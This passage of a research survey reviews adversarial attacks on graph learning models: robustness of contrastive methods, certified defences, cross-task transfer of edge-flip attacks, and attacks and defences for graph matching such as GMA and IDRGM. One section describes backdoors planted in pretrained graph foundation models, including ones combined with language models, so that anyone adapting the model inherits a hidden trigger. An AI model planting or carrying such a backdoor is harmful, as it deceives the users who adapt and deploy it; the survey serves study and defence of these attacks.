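| Metattack | 75.9 | 61.7 | 59.2 | 29.5 | 82.1 | 80.1 |

The comparison has no clean baseline, so the change between the two budgets is the best guide to the damage. The spectral attack, designed for random walks, did no extra harm on the two citation graphs when its budget grew tenfold. CLGA did more harm at the larger budget, but Metattack was far stronger on both graphs, even though its surrogate was an ordinary classifier. Knowing the labels therefore still gives the attacker a great advantage when the operator later uses the vectors to predict those labels. CLGA also lowered link prediction accuracy.

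Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, tested whether contrastive training makes models more robust. They used adaptive evasion attacks because earlier claims of robustness often rested on random noise or on attacks planned against other models. The task was graph classification, which assigns one class to a whole graph. The table shows the percentage of its accuracy that each model lost when attacks changed 5% of the edges.

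| Model | Training | PROTEINS | NCI1 | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | With labels | 8.0 | 54.6 | 87.6 |
| GIN | With labels | 30.2 | 49.2 | 74.5 |
| InfoGraph | Contrastive | 50.8 | 78.1 | 68.9 |
| GraphCL | Contrastive | 38.9 | 55.9 | 75.3 |
| AD-GCL | Contrastive | 64.3 | 80.0 | 61.7 |

The contrastive models lost more than both supervised ones on the first two datasets, but not on DD. The results show that contrastive training doesn't reliably protect a model. They don't prove that it causes the weakness, because each model kept its original architecture, and the gap between GCN and GIN on PROTEINS suggests that architecture matters a lot. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) examines a related weakness in recommender systems and proposes a defence.

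### A certificate for contrastive vectors

Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, gave a guarantee against such attacks. Their definition of robustness needs no labels. It requires that, after the attack, a node's vector is still more similar to that of a matching example than to that of any non-matching one. To certify this, they use randomised smoothing with edge deletions only. They also drop random edges from one of the two copies during training so that the model learns to handle this noise.

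On the arXiv citation graph, 43.96% of test nodes were correctly classified and certified against any 10 added edges, compared with about 65% accuracy on the clean graph. This guarantee requires a very high probability of deleting each edge from the random copies of the graph. At a probability of 0.9, all ten added edges disappear from only 35% of the copies, which is too few for a guarantee. At 0.999, certified accuracy hardly depends on the number of added edges, because almost no edges remain in the model's input. Some of the certified accuracy may therefore come from the papers' features alone.

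The guarantee also depends on a task more than its definition suggests. Lin and colleagues prove that it carries over to later tasks, but they assume that the similarities learned in training match the classes in those tasks. In practice, they calculate each certificate from the votes of a classifier trained with labels. The certificate covers edges added after training, but not deletions or poisoned training data.

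### Backdoors in pretrained graph models

A graph foundation model is trained on graphs from many fields, and its users then adapt it to their own data and tasks. Recent attacks on these models often plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular attribute, node or small subgraph. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) states the attacker's two conditions as

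$$g(G\oplus\Delta)=y_{\text{target}},\qquad g(G)\approx g_{\text{clean}}(G)$$

where $g$ is the model with the backdoor, $g_{\text{clean}}$ is one trained only on clean data, and $G\oplus\Delta$ is a graph with the trigger added. Unlike the attacks above, a backdoor is meant to leave ordinary performance intact, so a user who tests the model on clean graphs would see nothing wrong. The paper studies models that combine graphs with language models, and attacks them during prompt tuning, in which the user trains a small added input and leaves the large model as it is.

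*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) explains why older graph backdoors don't transfer easily to this setting. Their designers assumed that the attacker knows the labels of the final task, that the training graph and the user's graph come from the same field, and that the user never changes the model. With a foundation model, the attacker may have to plant the backdoor before the final classes exist, in a model that users will later retrain on unfamiliar graphs. The paper introduces GFM-BA, an attack for these conditions in which anyone who adapts the published model inherits the backdoor, even if their own data is clean.

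## Does an attack built for one task harm the others?

Several systems can depend on the same records. *GraphAttacker* gives the example of phishing on a blockchain, which researchers have tried to detect with node classification, link prediction and graph classification. Someone who alters the transactions to fool one of these detectors also changes the input of the others, so the operator needs to know whether testing one detector against attacks covers the rest. A person who rearranges their friendships to leave a detected community may also want to know whether the changes hide their ties from a link predictor.

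Most transfer results so far don't show whether an attack built for one task harms another, because they test the same task on a different model. For example, when an attack planned on a graph convolutional network also fools DeepWalk, researchers are still counting misclassified nodes. An attack transfers between tasks when flips chosen to harm one task also harm another. Researchers also sometimes reuse an attack's search method with a new objective. The method then chooses new flips for the new task, so its success isn't evidence of what the original flips would have done.

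### The same flips under three tasks

A small example from the section on community detection shows why an attack on one task may not harm another. A link between c and d joined the triangles {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}. After a lost its link to b and gained links to d and e, an algorithm that maximises modularity moved a to the other group.

Suppose that the first triangle's members score +1 in the simple averaging model and the second's score −1. The three changes lower a's average from 1 to 0, which leaves its class undecided. They also move a out of its community, but they don't make the dropped link between a and b any harder to predict, because a and b still share c as a friend and their common neighbours score is still 1.

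If b befriends e in the original graph instead, the highest possible modularity falls from 0.357 to 0.25. The best division is still the two triangles, so nobody changes group, and nobody's average changes sign. An attacker can therefore lower modularity without moving a targeted person to another group.

Attacks on node classification mostly add edges between classes, and adding edges never removes a shared neighbour. Suppose a target has four friends and a hidden link to another person, who also has four friends, three of them shared with the target. Nettack's budget allows six changes here, and six new edges to nodes of another class are enough to change the target's class in the averaging model. If none of the new neighbours is a friend of the other person, the hidden pair's common neighbours score stays at 3, but its Sørensen score, which divides by the sum of the two degrees, falls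 from 0.75 to 0.43. The target also gains shared neighbours with many strangers, so false links become more plausible.

Conversely, the target can reduce the common neighbours score to zero by dropping the three shared friends. If all four friends belong to the target's class, the predicted class does not change.

### Nettack's edges on other models

Zügner and colleagues also trained two other models on the graphs that Nettack had altered: DeepWalk with a simple classifier, and a column network, which is a different type of graph neural network. The table shows the percentage of targets that each model classified correctly. The random attack and the budget were the same as in their main experiment.

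| Graph | DeepWalk, no attack | DeepWalk, Nettack | DeepWalk, random | Column network, no attack | Column network, Nettack | Column network, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82 | 2 | 46 | 84 | 17 | 52 |
| Citeseer | 71 | 1 | 38 | 76 | 20 | 52 |
| PolBlogs | 63 | 6 | 30 | 92 | 47 | 56 |

Nettack carried over better to DeepWalk, which has no graph convolutions and ignores features, than to the other neural network. DeepWalk's use of random walks helps explain this. If Nettack uses its whole budget to add edges, a target with four neighbours ends up with ten, and 60% of the walks that start at the target go to a new neighbour first. This moves the target's vector towards the wrong class.

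A link predictor that used these vectors would probably make mistakes about the target too, but Zügner and colleagues measured only how the target was classified. The effect on the rest of the graph should be small, since six changes are less than 0.1% of the edges in Cora-ML. A targeted attack is therefore unlikely to do much harm to a task scored over the whole graph.

Bojchevski and Günnemann report results for both node classification and link prediction, but they used a different version of their spectral attack for each, so the results don't show whether an attack built for one task harms the other. The classification results come from the general version, which isn't built for a particular task. For link prediction, they chose flips by estimating each flip's effect on the average precision of the target links.

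The general version did harm label propagation, a classifier that uses no embedding. After 500 deletions on Cora-ML, label propagation lost 9.0% of its score, compared with 5.2% for DeepWalk. Small differences in these results may be noise, though, since deleting the 250 most central edges lowered the score of a graph convolutional network by 6.3%, while deleting 500 lowered it by only 0.6%.

### Nine embeddings on two tasks

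*A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2022) compared nine embedding methods under 14 attacks. Four methods learn from random walks or similar samples of nearby nodes (DeepWalk, node2vec, LINE and VERSE), four factorise a matrix (GraRep, HOPE, NetMF and M-NMF), and one, SDNE, is a deep neural network. The attacks follow simple rules and use no gradients. Eleven add, delete or rewire edges at random or according to node degree. The other three, including DICE, use the nodes' true classes.

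The first task was node classification on Cora and Citeseer. The second, on PolBlogs and a Facebook network, was network reconstruction, in which a classifier uses the vectors to tell connected pairs of nodes from unconnected ones. The classifier was trained on the attacked graph and tested on pairs from the original graph. Mara and colleagues let each attack change 20% of the edges, and also varied the random attacks from 10% to 90%.

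Classification suffered much more than reconstruction, and the ranking of both attacks and embedding methods depended on the task:

| | Node classification | Network reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Additions or deletions, at 20% | Additions did more harm | Deletions did slightly more harm |
| Most harmful deletions | Edges between high-degree and low-degree nodes | Edges whose two ends have the highest total degree |
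| Random rewiring | More harmful than adding or deleting alone | About as harmful as the others |
| Differences under random additions | NetMF and M-NMF held up slightly better | node2vec, LINE and SDNE steadily got worse |
| Differences under random deletions | All methods did about equally well | HOPE got much worse once 60% of edges were gone |

DeepWalk and node2vec both learn from random walks, but only node2vec was among the exceptions in reconstruction. Mara and colleagues suggest that added edges remove useful counterexamples that node2vec, LINE and SDNE need for training. This seems unlikely to explain much on Facebook, where even a 90% increase in edges joins only about 1% of the unjoined pairs.

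The gap between the tasks is also hard to interpret because each task was tested on its own graphs. The average node has about 4 neighbours in Cora and 44 in the Facebook network. Losing a fifth of them leaves about 3 in Cora and 35 in the Facebook network, so density alone could make reconstruction look robust. Reconstruction is also easier than link prediction, because with 20% of the edges removed, the embedding is still trained on the other 80% of the links it must recover.

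Choosing edges by degree did little more harm than choosing them at random. When deletions had to leave the network connected, the average classification score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.637 after degree-based deletions and 0.651 after random ones. Letting random deletions disconnect the network lowered the score to 0.612. Scores were much lower when 10% of nodes had labels than when half did, and this gap widened as the attacker added edges.

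An attack can even help the task it was designed to harm. Mara and colleagues ran DICE on a database network from the University of Antwerp, where nodes are students, courses, rooms and so on, and a node's class is its type. Every edge joins two different types, so DICE has no same-class edges to delete, and the edges it adds reinforce the existing pattern. A classifier using node2vec vectors made fewer mistakes as the attack budget grew. On a network of internet companies, where 71% of edges join companies in the same line of business, its mistakes increased with the budget.

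### One generator, retrained for each task

The system in *GraphAttacker* attacks node classification, link prediction and graph classification with the same generator. For a single node or link, it works as follows:

1. Take the part of the graph within a few steps of the target and add some nodes from elsewhere, so that there are enough useful edges to create.
2. Compute a vector for each node with a graph convolutional network, turn the vectors into edge probabilities, and keep the edges with a probability above 0.5.
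3. Train a second network to tell the altered subgraph from the original, and train the generator to fool it.
4. Give the altered subgraph to a model of the task under attack, and train the generator to make that model give the wrong answer.

To switch tasks, the attacker replaces the model in the last step and trains again, so each task gets its own flips. The researchers generated 20 altered graphs per target and counted the attack as successful if at least one worked.

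The attacks targeted both nodes and links in Cora, so the two tasks can be compared on the same graph. The table shows the percentage of targets on which each attack succeeded and the average number of edges it changed. GraphAttacker could change up to 5% of all edges.

| Task | Model | GraphAttacker, success | GraphAttacker, edges changed | DICE, success | DICE, edges changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
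| Node classification | Graph convolutional network | 98.4 | 6 | 52.4 | 9 |
| Node classification | DeepWalk | 96.0 | 6 | 91.8 | 7 |
| Link prediction | Graph autoencoder | 65.0 | 54 | 4.6 | 53 |
| Link prediction | DeepWalk | 95.1 | 34 | 61.9 | 23 |

The researchers conclude that link prediction is harder to attack than node classification. The edge counts support this, since successfully attacking DeepWalk took about five times as many edge changes for a link as for a node. But the success rates depend as much on the model as on the task. GraphAttacker succeeded against DeepWalk about equally often on both tasks, and most of its failures on link prediction were against the autoencoder.

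For graph classification, changing only the edges fooled the model on 59% to 84% of graphs, depending on the dataset. In the NCI1 dataset, where graphs have about 32 edges each, the average attack made 79 changes. That is enough to replace every edge, so the correct class may well have changed too.

The researchers tested defences only for node classification. After they retrained the graph convolutional network on examples of each attack, GraphAttacker's success rate on Cora fell from 98% to 66%, while Nettack's fell from 91% to 37%. They attribute the difference to the variety of GraphAttacker's examples, which makes the attack harder for a model to learn.

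### Borrowed attacks on graph matching

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Graph Matching*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built GMA, an attack on graph matching, which is the task of pairing up the same entities in two graphs. For comparison, they also ran five attacks from single-graph tasks, including CD-ATTACK from community detection. They replaced each attack's original objective with the matching error, so these attacks also chose new flips for graph matching.

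Zhang and colleagues report that their attack strategies also carry over to other graph learning models. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Graph Matching* (2020), one reviewer says the supplement generalises the method to node classification and link prediction. But a generalised method can choose different edges for each task, as GraphAttacker does. If it does, its results would not show that a graph altered to disrupt matching also disrupts the other two tasks.

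### The evidence compared

The table below distinguishes the task an attack was built for from the objective used to choose its edges. The matching results are the rise in the mismatching rate, in percentage points, averaged over three matching methods on three pairs of graphs.

| Attack | Built for | Edges chosen to harm | Tested on | Budget | Result | Result of simple changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
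| Nettack, Cora-ML | Node classification | Node classification | Node classification with DeepWalk | Degree plus two | 80 points fewer correct | 36 points fewer (random) |
| Spectral attack, Cora-ML | Embedding | DeepWalk's training loss | Node classification | 6.3% of edges | Score down 5.2% | Down 0.7% (central edges) |
| Spectral attack, link version, Cora-ML | Link prediction | Link prediction | Link prediction | 12.5% of edges | Precision down almost 10% | Smaller fall |
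| Degree-based deletions | No task | No task | Node classification | 20% of edges | F1 of 0.637 | F1 of 0.651 (random) |
| GraphAttacker, Cora | Three tasks | Link prediction | Link prediction with an autoencoder | Up to 5% of edges | 65% of links | 4.6% (DICE) |
| RL-S2V | Node and graph classification | Graph matching | Graph matching | 5% of edges | Up 4.5 | Up 3.5 (random) |
| GF-Attack | Embedding | Graph matching | Graph matching | 5% of edges | Up 7.0 | Up 3.5 (random) |
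| CD-ATTACK | Community detection | Graph matching | Graph matching | 5% of edges | Up 8.0 | Up 3.5 (random) |
| Meta-Self | Node classification | Graph matching | Graph matching | 5% of edges | Up 10.4 | Up 3.5 (random) |
| Relaxed attack of Xu and colleagues | Node classification | Graph matching | Graph matching | 5% of edges | Up 11.7 | Up 3.5 (random) |
| GMA | Graph matching | Graph matching | Graph matching | 5% of edges | Up 17.1 | Up 3.5 (random) |

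In these experiments, the researchers never chose edges to harm one task and then measured the damage to another. The experiments do show that search methods can be reused across tasks, though some adapt better than others. RL-S2V did worse than random changes in three of its nine graph matching tests, while the relaxed attack raised the mismatching rate more than three times as much as random changes did.

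The best evidence that one attack can harm several tasks comes from attacks that don't target a particular task. CLGA, the attack on contrastive learning from the last section, lowered accuracy in both node classification and link prediction. This is expected, because CLGA is designed to spoil the vectors themselves. An attacker who wants to mislead one link predictor isn't trying to do that, and the examples above show that the flips they choose could leave a classifier's answers unchanged.

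## What changes when the task compares two graphs?

Graph matching is the task of finding nodes in different graphs that represent the same entity. For example, a person may have one account on Last.fm, a music site, and another on LiveJournal, a blogging site. A matching program, or matcher, takes both friendship networks and returns a list of account pairs. Zijie Zhang (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Models on Multi-Graph Scenarios*, defines the task for any number of graphs. For each pair of graphs, the matcher maps every node in one to a node in the other, and no two nodes share a counterpart.

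Supervised matchers learn from anchor pairs, nodes already known to represent the same entity. Unsupervised matchers have no anchors and score a match by how well the two neighbourhoods agree. Both rely on the consistency assumption that the same entity has similar surroundings in both graphs. If Ana's friends on one site are mostly her friends on the other, a matcher can find her second account even when the user names differ.

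Researchers use three similar scores. The mismatching rate is the share of test nodes that the matcher pairs wrongly, and Hits@1 is the share it pairs correctly. Precision@30 counts a success whenever the true counterpart is among the matcher's top 30 candidates.

### The same flip can be harmless or harmful

An attacker on a single graph can ask how much damage one edge does. In graph matching, the answer depends on what happens in the other graph. A simple way to see this is to count how often two graphs disagree under a proposed matching:

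$$d(P)=\tfrac12\,\lVert A_1-PA_2P^\top\rVert^2$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ are the adjacency matrices, and $P$ reorders the nodes of the second graph according to the matching. The norm adds up the squares of all entries, and the factor of one half corrects for each edge filling two cells. So $d$ is the number of pairs of people who are friends in one network but not in the other.

Suppose two sites both contain the five friends from the first section. Ana, Ben and Cara know one another, Cara knows Dev, and Dev knows Eli. The table gives the number of disagreements for the true matching and two wrong ones.

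| Change | True matching | Ana and Ben swapped | Ben swapped with Cara, and Dev with Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben befriends Eli on both sites | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben befriends Eli on one site, Ana befriends Eli on the other | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Even without an attack, a matching method can't distinguish Ana from Ben using edges alone, because they have the same position in the network. With an anchor pair for Ana, it can.

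Both attacks in the table add one edge to each network. When Ben befriends Eli on both sites, the true matching stays perfect, but a new rival matching fits equally well because Ben's position is now the same as Cara's and Dev's is the same as Eli's. An anchor for Ana is then no longer enough to identify everyone. When the two sites gain different edges, the true matching has two disagreements and a wrong one has none, so a matcher that finds the best possible agreement will pair Ana with Ben.

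Several papers measure how quickly matching gets worse as random changes make two copies of a graph differ. *T-GAE* (2023) starts with identical copies, where the task reduces to graph isomorphism (deciding how two graphs with the same structure correspond), and most of the tested methods match well. In *Graph Alignment via Dual-Pass Spectral Encoding and Latent Space Communication* (2025), the accuracy of existing methods fell sharply when up to 5% of the edges differed. Newer methods tolerate larger differences. On two real datasets, the matcher introduced in *Towards Effective and Efficient Graph Alignment without Supervision* (2026) did better with 50% of the edges perturbed than two older methods did with none perturbed.

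None of these tests involves an attacker. Both attacks in the table above need exactly the right edges, which random noise would rarely hit in a large graph.

### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker may control either graph or both. A user can edit their own profile on each site, while a company may control only its own records. Access to both graphs helps the attacker. In *A Low-cost, High-impact Node Injection Approach for Attacking Social Network Alignment* (2023), which tests fake-account attacks, the average Precision@30 of five matchers on one dataset was 0.65 when the attacker targeted one network and 0.45 when they targeted both. Theoretical work such as *Robust Graph Matching when Nodes are Corrupt* (2023) also allows changes to both graphs.

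An attacker can also target the anchor pairs. A false anchor trains the matcher to treat two different people as the same person, and because the matcher applies one learned mapping to everybody, the mistake can affect other pairs. *RANA* (2025) treats wrong anchors and wrong edges as separate kinds of noise. Its experiments on Facebook and Twitter simulate human labellers who are right only 60% to 90% of the time. These mistakes are accidental, and an attacker who chose which anchors to falsify would probably do more harm with the same number.

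Most attacks on graph matching change only edges. They usually count as poisoning, because a matcher normally trains on the same graphs it matches.

### Moving copies apart and hiding them in a crowd

*Integrated Defense for Resilient Graph Matching* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two types of edge attack. Inter-graph dispersion pushes an entity's copies in the two graphs apart, so that they no longer look like the same node. Intra-graph assembly moves a node closer to similar nodes in its own graph, so that the matcher picks one of them instead. In the five-person example, adding different edges on the two sites resembles dispersion, while adding the same edge on both resembles assembly, because the copies still match each other but now also look like other nodes.

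Many matchers give each node a vector and pair the nodes whose vectors are closest. Imagine that the $K$ copies of an entity in $K$ clean graphs all have the same vector, and that an attacker can move each copy by at most a distance $\varepsilon$. The best the attacker can do is to spread the copies evenly over the surface of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Every two copies are then the same distance apart:

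$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2K}{K-1}}$$

This arrangement is called a regular simplex. For two graphs it is a line with the copies at its ends, $2\varepsilon$ apart. For three it is an equilateral triangle with sides of $1.73\varepsilon$, and for four a regular tetrahedron with edges of $1.63\varepsilon$. An attacker who can alter only one of two graphs achieves a separation of $\varepsilon$, half of what is possible by altering both.

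The ball is an idealisation, because edge flips are discrete and the same number of flips can move one node's vector much further than another's. Real attacks will therefore rarely produce an exact simplex.

Placing a node among many similar nodes disrupts matching even if the node's copies in the two graphs barely move apart. If 20 nodes in the second graph fit equally well, a matcher that has to choose one finds the right one only 5% of the time. Ordinary sparse graphs already contain such groups, since all nodes whose only link goes to the same hub have identical neighbours.

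### The loss over two graphs

GMA, the attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, combines both ideas. They describe it as the first study of adversarial attacks on graph matching. They represent each node by its row of the adjacency matrix, so $v_i^1$ lists the neighbours of node $i$ in the first graph. The matcher learns a mapping $M$ that makes the average of $\lVert M(v_i^1)-v_k^2\rVert^2$ over the anchor pairs as small as possible. The attacker changes edges in both graphs to maximise

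$$\sum_{(i,k)}\Big[\lVert M(\hat v_i^1)-\hat v_k^2\rVert^2+\hat f(\hat v_i^1)+\hat g(\hat v_k^2)\Big]$$

where the hats on $v$ mark altered nodes. The first term is dispersion, because it grows as the two copies of an entity move apart. The other two are assembly, with $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ estimating how crowded each node's surroundings are in its own graph.

The sum runs over the test pairs, so the attacker has to know which nodes match. Someone who doesn't want their own two accounts linked knows one such pair, but few attackers would know thousands. In the published reviews of Zhang and colleagues' paper, one reviewer suggested a version that doesn't need the true pairs, because someone who wants to anonymise a social network may be unable to collect them.

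The crowding terms use kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate how common values like a given one are. It places a small bump on every data point and adds up the heights of the bumps at the place of interest. With bell-shaped bumps of the same width $b$ in every column, the estimate is proportional to

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-h(v,v_i)/2b^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $h(v,v_i)$ is the number of entries in which two rows differ. With $b=1$, a node whose neighbour list differs in two places adds 0.37 to the sum, and one that differs in ten places adds 0.007. A node in a dense region therefore shares nearly all its neighbours, and non-neighbours, with many others.

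GMA uses a separate kernel width for each column in its density estimate. It starts with wide kernels in every column and narrows them only where a small change in width would greatly alter the estimate. It then corrects the result with a single Gaussian distribution fitted to all the rows. GMA estimates the two graphs separately because their structures differ.

### Learning where to start the search

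The attacker now needs edge flips that raise this loss. Projected gradient descent, which Xu and colleagues used for node classification, normally starts from the unaltered graph and follows the gradient. Zhang and colleagues argue that this path is often too slow to cross the matcher's decision boundary within a small budget, so GMA learns better starting points:

1. Divide the target pairs into batches.
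2. For each pair, let two small neural networks (one per graph) propose altered neighbour lists as starting points.
3. From there, compute the gradient of the loss for both nodes, turn it into whole edge changes, and keep each node within its own budget. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. Record the loss for each batch and adjust the two networks so that they propose better starting points.

The last step is a form of meta-learning, which looks for parameters that adapt quickly to new tasks. Each batch $D_c$ is a task, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of both networks:

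$$\theta_c=\theta+\alpha\,e(D_c,\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\beta}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}e(D_c,\theta_c)$$

The first update adapts the networks to one batch, and the second changes the shared parameters so that this adaptation works well for all $C$ batches. The step sizes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The function $e$ should be the gradient of the final attack loss $a$, but whole edge flips leave no gradient to compute. The attacker estimates it by nudging the parameters in $S$ random directions $g_s$ and running the attack each time:

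$$e(D_c,\theta)\approx\frac{1}{S\lambda}\sum_{s=1}^{S}a(D_c,\theta+\lambda g_s)\,g_s$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the nudges. Directions that lead to stronger attacks get more weight. Metattack also borrows from meta-learning, but for another purpose, since it differentiates through the training of the model under attack.

Zhang and colleagues report that the total computation is on the order of the square of the number of nodes, which is typical of attacks that search a whole graph.

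### How many matches the attack destroyed

The experiments used three pairs of graphs:

| Data | Graphs | Nodes | Known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | Two versions of a map of internet networks and their connections | 10,900 and 11,113 | 6,462 |
| SNS | Last.fm and LiveJournal | 5,682 and 17,828 | 2,138 |
| DBLP | Co-authors in computer science, 2013 and 2014 | 28,478 and 26,455 | 4,000 |

The experiments used a random 10% of the known pairs as anchors and the rest for testing. The three matchers were SNNA, which is designed to make the nodes of one network statistically resemble those of the other; CrossMNA, which learns vectors both within and across networks; and DGMC, which checks whether the neighbours of two matched nodes also match each other.

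The next table shows mismatching rates (%) with 5% of the edges perturbed. The "adapted" column gives the best result of the five attacks adapted from single-graph tasks.

| Data | Matcher | Clean | Random | Best adapted | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | SNNA | 53.9 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| AS | CrossMNA | 46.6 | 49.9 | 59.1 | 62.9 |
| AS | DGMC | 34.7 | 37.6 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| SNS | SNNA | 45.2 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 61.2 |
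| SNS | CrossMNA | 50.4 | 52.0 | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| SNS | DGMC | 41.6 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| DBLP | SNNA | 56.1 | 59.8 | 68.7 | 74.2 |
| DBLP | CrossMNA | 51.9 | 54.0 | 66.6 | 74.3 |
| DBLP | DGMC | 63.2 | 68.8 | 75.4 | 80.7 |

GMA was the strongest attack in all nine tests, beating the best adapted attack by 1 to 8 percentage points. With DGMC on DBLP, it reduced the share of correct matches from 36.8% to 19.3%, a loss of almost half. Random changes eliminated 15% of the correct matches, and the best adapted attack eliminated a third. On AS, GMA eliminated 31% of DGMC's correct matches.

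The matchers were already wrong about half the time on clean data. Many of their correct matches probably won by a small margin, and a matcher with wider margins might lose less accuracy under attack. The results therefore apply more to matching under difficult conditions, with few anchors (known pairs) and graphs that really differ, than to matching in general. When Zhang and colleagues increased the share of anchors used for training from 2% to 25%, Precision@30 rose steadily under every attack, although GMA still visibly reduced it at 20% or more.

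The 5% budget is also large relative to the number of test pairs. If it applies to each graph, the attacker has about 12,100 flips on DBLP to disrupt 3,600 test pairs, or more than three flips per pair. On AS, there is about one flip for every two pairs. Only nodes with a known counterpart count towards the score, so an attacker who knows which nodes those are can ignore the rest of the graph.

### Does the crowding matter?

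The main new idea in GMA is its use of dense regions, which Zhang and colleagues say make a node harder to match and the attack's changes harder to notice. The reviewers questioned both claims.

One reviewer suspected that most of the damage comes from the first term of the loss, which pushes true pairs apart and needs no density estimate. In an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method, Zhang and colleagues found that the complete attack and the density component alone each did more damage than the learned starting points alone. The reviewer replied that this still left open which term of the loss matters.

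Zeru Zhang, one of GMA's developers, later tested an attack called SSPGD on the same data in the thesis *Adversarial Attack Detection and Defense in Graph Alignment and Text-to-Image Generation* (2025). SSPGD has no density term. It addresses a different weakness of gradient attacks, which is that they have almost no gradient to follow when the model is confident.

The gradient in this attack includes the factor $1-\sigma(x)$, where $x$ is the matcher's score for a pair and $\sigma$ maps scores to the range from 0 to 1. At a score of 10, this factor is 0.00005. If the attacker multiplies all scores by 0.2, the candidates keep the same order, so the matches don't change, but the factor rises to 0.12. The scaling also multiplies the gradient by 0.2, so overall the gradient becomes about 500 times as large. SSPGD chooses the multiplier using the matcher's derivatives, so the attacker needs access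 to them.

| Attack | DGMC on AS | DGMC on DBLP | Average of all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 63.2 | 49.3 |
| Projected gradients alone | 48.4 | 71.2 | 59.0 |
| GMA | 54.9 | 80.7 | 66.4 |
| SSPGD | 53.8 | 82.4 | 68.6 |

SSPGD had a higher mismatching rate than GMA in eight of the nine tests, so an attacker can do as much damage without targeting dense regions, as long as the gradients are informative. However, GMA beat plain projected gradients by a wide margin. Some of that margin may come from GMA's starting points, but the ablation suggests that the density component contributed too.

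The case for unnoticeable changes is weaker. A reviewer pointed out that the budget determines how visible an attack is. If a node has two edges, changing one is obvious however many similar nodes surround it, and people don't judge the density of a graph as they judge the density of a crowd. Another reviewer asked for evidence that the changes were unnoticeable. Zhang and colleagues recommend a limit of two or three changes per node, which is below the average degree in their graphs but enough to replace every neighbour of many low-degree nodes.

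Two reviewers also asked why the method assumes that graph data follow a Gaussian distribution. One of them was satisfied with the reply, but the assumption fits adjacency rows poorly. In the first AS graph, only about one entry in 1,900 is a 1. In a Gaussian with the same mean and spread, a 1 would be 44 standard deviations above the mean and would essentially never occur. GMA can still work as an attack, because its success depends on the flips it finds, not on the accuracy of its density estimate. But the estimate is a poor guide to which neighbourhoods are common.

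The borrowed attacks are also weak baselines, since most came from work on node classification. An attack designed for graph matching might have been a stronger baseline. The reviewers had to ask how Zhang and colleagues had adapted the borrowed attacks. The conference accepted the paper and asked them to address the remaining concerns in revision.

### A defence that looks for simplexes

Ren and colleagues, some of whom also developed GMA, built a matcher called IDRGM to resist both dispersion and assembly. To counter dispersion, IDRGM treats the copies of an entity in several graphs as a match if they form a near-perfect simplex of limited size, on the assumption that an attacker pushed them there.

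To test a candidate group of $K$ nodes, one from each graph, IDRGM moves the centre of their vectors to zero and measures their average distance $R$ from it. In a regular simplex, the inner product of every two of the shifted vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$ is $-R^2/(K-1)$. The score for regularity is the average, over sampled pairs of these vectors, of

$$\exp\!\left[-\pi\Big(w_i^\top w_j+\frac{R^2}{K-1}\Big)^2\right]$$

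which is 1 for a perfect simplex. IDRGM multiplies this average, $\tau$, by a factor $h$ that stays close to 1 while $R$ is within the estimated attack radius $\varepsilon$ and falls towards 0 for larger groups. The estimate of $\varepsilon$ is the average value of $R$ for the anchors.

IDRGM counters assembly by spreading out crowded nodes. It estimates the distribution of the node vectors in each graph, finds the densest regions and computes the average distance $d_y$ between nodes in each region. For the estimate, Ren and colleagues use phase-type distributions rather than assuming a Gaussian. Phase-type distributions describe how long a random process takes to pass through several stages, and they can approximate any distribution of positive values.

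Training then minimises

$$\mathcal L_E+\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_M\,(1-\tau h)\big]+\sum_y\frac{1}{d_y}$$

where $\mathcal L_E$ keeps linked nodes close together within each graph, and $\mathcal L_M$ pulls the copies of each anchor together across graphs. The last term is large when nodes crowd together. For test nodes, $\mathcal L_M(1-\tau h)$ serves as the distance between candidates, so a suspicious simplex counts as a distance of almost zero.

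The simplex test needs at least three graphs, and Ren and colleagues used three in each experiment. Any two points are opposite each other around their midpoint, so they always form a perfect simplex. With only two graphs, $\tau$ is therefore 1 for every candidate pair, right or wrong, and the test can use only the distance between the two points.

An attacker can also avoid the expected shape. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and three copies start at the same point. If the attacker moves two of them one unit in one direction and the third one unit in the opposite direction, $\tau$ is only about 0.35, and the third copy is two units from the others, farther than in the regular triangle. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may alter only some of the graphs, and suggest leaving out nodes that don't fit the pattern and testing the rest. With three graphs, that leaves two nodes, which always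 pass the test.

### What the defence achieved

The tests used 30% of the known pairs as anchors and perturbed 5% of the edges. One attack was Bojchevski and Günnemann's spectral attack, designed to degrade DeepWalk embeddings. The other matchers in the table have no specific defence against attacks on matching, although GroupSort limits how much a change in its input can alter its output. All figures are Hits@1 (%), so higher is better for the defender.

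| Matcher | AS, random | AS, spectral | AS, GMA | DBLP, random | DBLP, spectral | DBLP, GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINAL | 25.2 | 19.7 | 21.3 | 12.4 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| G-CREWE | 17.6 | 16.3 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 8.1 | 10.2 |
| DGMC | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
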